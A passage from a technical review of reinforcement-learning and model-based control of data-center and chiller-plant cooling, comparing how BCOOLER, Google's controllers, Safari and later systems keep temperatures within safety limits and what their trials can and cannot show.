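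A trial designed to measure energy savings can't provide enough evidence about rare, serious failures. Even if BCOOLER had run for 45 days without one, the true risk could be as high as about 6 percent per day, or one failure every two to three weeks, with 95 percent confidence. This estimate assumes that each day is independent and equally risky. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a year, BCOOLER would have to run for about three years without a serious failure.

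### Why no safeguard has its own result

Luo and colleagues ran no ablations in the live trials, so they didn't measure what each component contributed by removing it. Weather, load and equipment kept changing, so each version of the controller would have had to run long enough to cover a range of conditions, and the team didn't have that much time.

The BCOOLER paper lists eight measures for dealing with the difficulties of real plants, including the hand-written rules for chillers, the training on BCOOLER's own data and the adjustments to the constraints. If it took three months to test the system without one of these measures, testing all eight in turn would take two years at one site. By then, sensors might have drifted and chillers lost efficiency, so the first test would no longer be comparable with the last. It would also be hard to justify removing a safeguard from a plant that serves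 real people.

The team compared versions of the neural networks on unit tests, but the scores don't measure how many violations each version prevented.

The trials therefore can't show how much of BCOOLER's compliance came from the forecast filter, the uncertainty margin, the chiller rules or the on-site checks.

Engineers could have answered part of the question without extra time on the plant. They could replay each five-minute cycle from the log, choose an action with and without the margin, and count how often the choice changed. If it changed in only 1 percent of cycles, the margin could have had little direct effect, while a change in half of them would be worth investigating further. The counts wouldn't show what would have happened under the other choice. Luo and colleagues report no such counts.

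### Whether the 2018 controller used reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the results of past actions. Predictive control instead uses a model of the plant to forecast the result of each option and picks the best. The 2018 controller clearly chose actions based on forecasts, but it is less clear whether it also used reinforcement learning.

Rawat's survey of reinforcement learning used outside simulations includes BCOOLER, but it doesn't count Google's data center cooling as a confirmed case unless a public, first-hand source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. Gamble and Gao give this objection some support, because they never use the term "reinforcement learning" and describe only neural networks that predict energy use and temperature. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to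 AI* called the system reinforcement learning and said it worked by trial and error, but it is a news report, not a first-hand source.

Luo and colleagues give a better reply when they call BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". Many of them worked for DeepMind or Google, so they were in a position to know. Rawat also describes BCOOLER as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" at Google's data centers, which is hard to reconcile with leaving those data centers out.

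Luo and colleagues don't specify which parts were similar, so their statement doesn't settle the matter. BCOOLER was close to predictive control, since it forecast the results of many options and picked one. But "reinforcement learning" is a better description, because BCOOLER's own decisions produced the data for the next day's networks, and it sometimes tried actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them.

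The 2018 controller probably shared the first feature, since its training data kept growing while it was in control. The evidence that it shared the second is weaker. The 2017 patent by Evans and colleagues describes a bonus for uncertain actions, but Gamble and Gao mention only that the controller discarded low-confidence actions.

This second feature matters more for the plant's safety than the name does. The filters and on-site checks can work the same way under either approach, but a controller that explores will sometimes choose an action because its effects are uncertain. Operators would want to know how often it does so and within what limits.

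### What became of the systems

In July 2022, DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the cooling in Google's data centers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022). Google had also begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers. No results from that service appear to have been published, and there is little later public information about the original controller.

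Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 for the company's data centers in 2025 but doesn't mention learned cooling control. Overhead has fallen 25 percent since 2013, when the average was 1.12, but that reduction includes all causes, such as new buildings and equipment, so it can't show how much the controller contributed.

The published highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* don't mention the controller either. They list nine products as helping customers and partners reduce emissions, including Nest thermostats and route planning in Google Maps, but none is a controller for chiller plants. The public record doesn't show whether Google still uses the 2018 system or a successor, how many data centers are involved, or whether the operating range became wider, as Gamble and Gao had expected.

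BCOOLER's later history is also unclear. In March 2026, Rawat described the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The optional AI service described in Trane's *Tracer® Chiller Plant Control* has a role like BCOOLER's in the trials, but no public source appears to show that it uses BCOOLER's algorithm.

Phaidra, the company that Jim Gao co-founded, has continued similar work. In its 2021 trial at Merck, Phaidra reported that the plant used 16.2 percent less energy with the software's recommendations than with the local SOO. This figure comes from the vendor and covers one plant over one month. Staff could decline recommendations, so the trial also provides little evidence of how safely the software would have run the plant alone.

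Phaidra now concentrates on data centers that run AI. It describes its current products as agents that use reinforcement learning and large language models, and says its staff include people from DeepMind, Google and Trane. GeekWire reports that Phaidra is working with the chip company Nvidia on the sudden increases in heat when a data center starts a large computing job. Operators often overcool their buildings to prepare for these increases, and Phaidra aims to make overcooling unnecessary.

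In September 2026, Phaidra announced that Aligned Data Centers was deploying Phaidra's Prism software, according to the company's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*. The announcement shows that Phaidra's business is active, but it isn't evidence of energy savings or of how well the software keeps a plant within its limits.

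## Other ways of enforcing limits on cooling control

BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits mainly by discarding actions that its networks predicted would break a limit. Other groups have penalized violations during training, planned ahead with a model of the plant, or corrected unsafe actions before sending them. Much of this work controls the air in server rooms through fan speeds, valve positions and air temperatures. A program can change all of these by small amounts, but BCOOLER also had to choose whole numbers of pumps and towers, so a method that works in a server room may not work in a chiller plant.

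### Penalties in the score

BCOOLER's team decided against penalties because it was hard to judge how much extra energy use was justified to avoid each violation. That depends on the circumstances, since an extra degree matters less in an empty building than in a full clinic. The penalties for the 24 observation constraints would also have to make sense relative to one another.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, the Australian university study, ranks its limits and penalizes its learning program only for the highest-ranked one it breaks, which avoids some of the need to weigh different goals against each other. The plant has four chillers that serve nine buildings. Its two hard limits are that the chillers' cooling must match the load and that the returning water must stay between 6.56 and 14°C. Power use affects the score only when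 an action meets both.

An expert can usually rank violations more easily than give each one a numerical weight, and a power saving can't make up for a violation in the same time step. But the program plans 24 hours ahead and adds up the scores, so it could still accept a violation at 2 p.m. if that raised later scores enough. Someone also has to choose the size of each penalty. The study describes no separate check on the action the trained program picks.

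The study appears to be a simulation and does not describe sending commands to a real chiller. Its plant model assumes that the pipes lose no heat, and it calculates power from curves, most of them fitted to the chillers' past operation. Over a two-month evaluation period, energy use was 66.49 MWh under the program, 28 percent less than the 92.35 MWh under the university's existing rules.

Better chiller efficiency explains only part of that saving. The average cooling per unit of electricity rose from 8.03 to 8.81, which would cut electricity use by about 9 percent for the same cooling. The rest of the saving implies that the chillers produced roughly a fifth less cooling, and the study attributes some of the saving to matching supply more closely to demand. On a real campus, this matching would depend on good load forecasts, because a forecast that was too low could leave the buildings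 short of cooling.

The program broke one lower-priority limit more often than the existing rules did. Each running chiller was supposed to carry at least 20 percent of its rated load, but the program sometimes ran chillers below this when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling. The smallest chiller, rated at 710 kW, can run as low as 142 kW without breaking the limit, so running it alone would probably have avoided some of these violations.

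### Planning with a model of the server floor

Model-predictive control uses a model to plan a series of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new sensor readings. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google project, separate from DeepMind's, that used this method on a server floor in a large data center. The controller adjusted the fan speed and water valve of several dozen air handling units, which blow air over pipes of chilled water and into the aisles between the servers.

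The model was linear, so each forecast was a weighted sum of readings and settings from the last five 30-second time steps. It assumed that a sensor responds directly only to nearby equipment. Units in similar positions shared the same weights, which reduced the amount of data needed.

To collect that data, the team varied every fan and valve at random for three hours:

next setting = current setting + random change between −Δ and Δ, kept between the minimum and maximum

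Past operation showed which range was safe, and Δ, the largest change allowed per step, limited the wear from sudden changes. For example, suppose a fan may run at 40 to 80 percent and change by up to 3 points per step. If it is at 79 percent and the program draws a change of +2, the fan goes to 80 percent, its upper limit.

This rule limits the equipment settings but not the resulting temperatures. A conference reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* asked whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points while exploring. The published reviews don't include the reply, and the paper doesn't mention a temperature at which exploration would have stopped.

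After exploring, the controller minimized this cost over its planned actions, shown here in simplified form:

cost = sum of q × (reading − target)² + sum of r × (setting − minimum setting)²

The weights q and r set the balance between staying on target and saving power and water. The ranges and step sizes remained hard limits, but temperature and air pressure appeared only in the objective the controller minimized. The controller could therefore let a temperature drift off target if correcting it took too much fan power. Engineers can leave room for this by setting the target below the real limit. Model-predictive control can also treat limits on predicted readings as hard constraints, but then there may be no plan that satisfies them all.

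To test how much the exploration helped, Lazic and colleagues trained a second model on a week of data from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data, and a third on three hours in which a controller always took the action it currently estimated to be best. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. When readings were close to their targets, the average cost was 110.2 for the model trained on exploration data, 117.9 for the one trained on the existing controllers' data and 140.4 for the third. BCOOLER's team had similar trouble with the data logged under rule-based control. The third model's poor result also suggests that BCOOLER's exploration mattered, since BCOOLER too took the action it estimated to be best in most cycles.

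The existing system gave each air handling unit its own controller, which reacted to nearby sensors. Lazic and colleagues compared a week under these controllers with one day under theirs, using the same type of temperature target:

| Entering water temperature | Server load (share of maximum) | Cost, existing controllers | Cost, model-predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5°C or below | 0.7 or below | 95.3 | 106.4 |
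| Above 20.5°C | 0.7 or below | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5°C or below | Above 0.7 | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 0.7 | 187.8 | 128.7 |

The new controller did best at high server loads, where coordinating the units probably matters most. Cooling cost 6 percent less with it than with the existing controllers, or about 9 percent less when it directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers.

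These comparisons leave out about a quarter of the data because the readings were too far from their targets. That is reasonable for comparing costs, but it removes the periods most useful for judging how well the controllers stayed within limits. The existing controllers held the temperature closer to its target, though at higher air pressure.

### Correcting an unsafe action with physics

A group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore let a learning program propose an action and then changed it only if a physical model predicted overheating. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their system Safari. In its simplest version, the model is a heat balance:

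room temperature = supply air temperature + server power / (k × airflow)

Here k is a constant fitted to past data. Suppose the servers use 100 kW, k is 1, and the program's proposed setting is 5 kg of air per second at 15°C. The forecast is 15 + 100/5 = 35°C, above the 32°C limit. Safari calculates the smallest change to the setting that lowers the forecast to 32°C. If a change of 1°C counts the same as a change of 1 kg per second, the new setting is about 5.79 kg per second at 14.7°C.

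The smallest change doesn't necessarily use the least energy. Raising the airflow from 5 to 5.79 increases fan power by about 55 percent, and supplying air at 12°C instead might use less energy. BCOOLER's search avoided this problem by comparing the predicted energy use of all the permitted actions.

A physical model has the advantage of needing no data from dangerous conditions. Wang and colleagues found that a neural network trained on ordinary operation forecast unsafe temperatures poorly. It became accurate only when its training data included random actions that overheated the room, and its average error was then below 0.5°C. A version of the heat balance that calculates how the temperature changes during each 15-minute control period had an average error below 0.9°C when fitted only to data from ordinary operation.

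All the tests were simulations. The learning program first copied an existing controller from its log, then practiced for 50 days. When server use followed a regular daily pattern, the 15-minute model allowed five violations, while a program trained with penalties had hundreds. Three quarters of Safari's violations were smaller than 0.81°C, while three quarters of those by the program trained with penalties were smaller than 14.5°C.

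A recorded pattern from a data center with 4,000 servers was harder because the load could change within a control period. Wang and colleagues therefore added a version that assumes server power will rise as fast as it ever has in the log:

| Controller | Average total power | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's standard controller | 110.69 kW | Not reported |
| Penalties only | 79.48 kW | 3,446 |
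| Safari, constant server power | 81.27 kW | 42 |
| Safari, fastest recorded rise | 82.22 kW | 18 |

Allowing for the fastest rise cut violations by more than half, to 18, and used about 1 percent more power. Wang and colleagues write that guaranteeing no violations is difficult because the room's temperature is partly random. As a last resort, they suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone when a sensor shows that the temperature is near the limit.

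The saving of about 26 percent is weak evidence of how much real plants would save. The standard controller adjusted only the supply air temperature, while the learning program also controlled the airflow. In the group's initial tests, much of the saving came from the servers' fans, which ran more slowly because the air was colder.

### Live tests reported in 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data center in China, where it controlled the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms. They trained it with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only logs of past operation, so it didn't experiment on the plant during training.

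It learned to respect temperature limits partly through a penalty, which for each sensor in the aisles of cold air was:

penalty = β × ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

With β = 1, the penalty is 0.13 at 2 degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 2 degrees above, which encourages the program to stay some distance below the limit. Training also penalized actions that differed from the logged ones, which the ordinary controllers had taken safely. Another term favored actions for which the program's forward and backward models of the room agreed, as the laws of physics require.

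As its own safeguard, the data center's operator let the program control only four units in a room at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Zhan and colleagues report no violations of safety or operating limits. The ordinary controllers also kept the cold aisles below their 25°C limit in a pair of 14-day runs, so the lack of violations doesn't show that learned control was safer. In a 48-hour comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the program's control, so it did not save energy by letting the servers get warmer.

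By the same calculation as for BCOOLER, a record of 2,000 hours (about 83 days) without a serious failure is compatible with a risk of up to about 3.5 percent per day. For some of those hours, including the 14-day run, ordinary controllers still ran most of the units in the room.

The reported saving of 14 to 21 percent is a fall in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers'. With every unit under learned control, this ratio fell from 4.42 to 3.40 percent in one room and from 6.03 to 4.85 percent in the other. The program tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further. This may have increased the work of the chillers and pumps, whose energy use the ratio doesn't include.

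Because violations were unacceptable in the data center, the team compared methods on a separate installation with 22 real servers and one cooling unit. Two other learned controllers used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed its 22°C limit. The team's own program had no violations in six-hour tests at three server loads.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies more on checks made while the system runs. Several learned controllers propose actions, and a digital twin (a simulation kept up to date with sensor data) predicts the result of each. The software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one and selects the best of the resulting actions. An engineer can then approve it, change it or choose a more conservative option.

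Zhang and colleagues report savings of up to 4.09 percent over conventional control without breaking the data center's service agreements. They describe their case studies as using a real data center's cooling system, which doesn't make clear whether the software controlled it live. Yonggang Wen of Nanyang worked on both this system and Safari. The saving is much smaller than Safari's, which may partly reflect a stronger baseline, although the two studies may not measure the same energy use.

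*LC-Opt* (2025) presents a simulated test environment for liquid-cooled data centers, which has not been used for live control. Its developers plan to test safety rules in simulation and then on hardware. They would then run the controller in "shadow mode", where it receives live readings and the software records its decisions without carrying them out. BCOOLER's operators could similarly inspect recommendations before letting them take effect.

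### What each method needs and can guarantee

| Method | What engineers must supply | Work in each cycle | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, as in BCOOLER | Logs with varied settings, a forecast for each limited reading, a safety margin | Up to a million network evaluations | Limits on commands; limits on readings only if the forecasts are right |
| Penalties | A size for each penalty, and a simulator or log for training | Usually one pass through a network | No limits on readings |
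| Model-predictive control, as Lazic and colleagues used it | Three hours of exploration, targets and cost weights | Optimizing about 1,200 variables every 30 seconds | Ranges and step sizes of commands |
| Physical correction, as in Safari | A heat model fitted to ordinary operation | At most 0.2 seconds of searching in the 15-minute version | Limits on readings only if the model is right and a safe correction exists |

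Filtering and correction both rely on one forecast being right, so the choice between them depends largely on which kind of model is easier to build. A single heat balance describes a well-mixed server room fairly well. Modeling a chiller plant requires equations for its chillers, towers, pumps and pipes, and BCOOLER's team had no simulator accurate enough to train it on. A linear model like the one used on Google's server floor would also poorly capture the effect of the number of running chillers, because adding a chiller saves power at high loads and wastes it at low ones.

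Like filtering, correction also lets an engineer change a limit without retraining the program. In Zhan and colleagues' design, the limit is part of the training score, so the team would have to retrain the program to change it.
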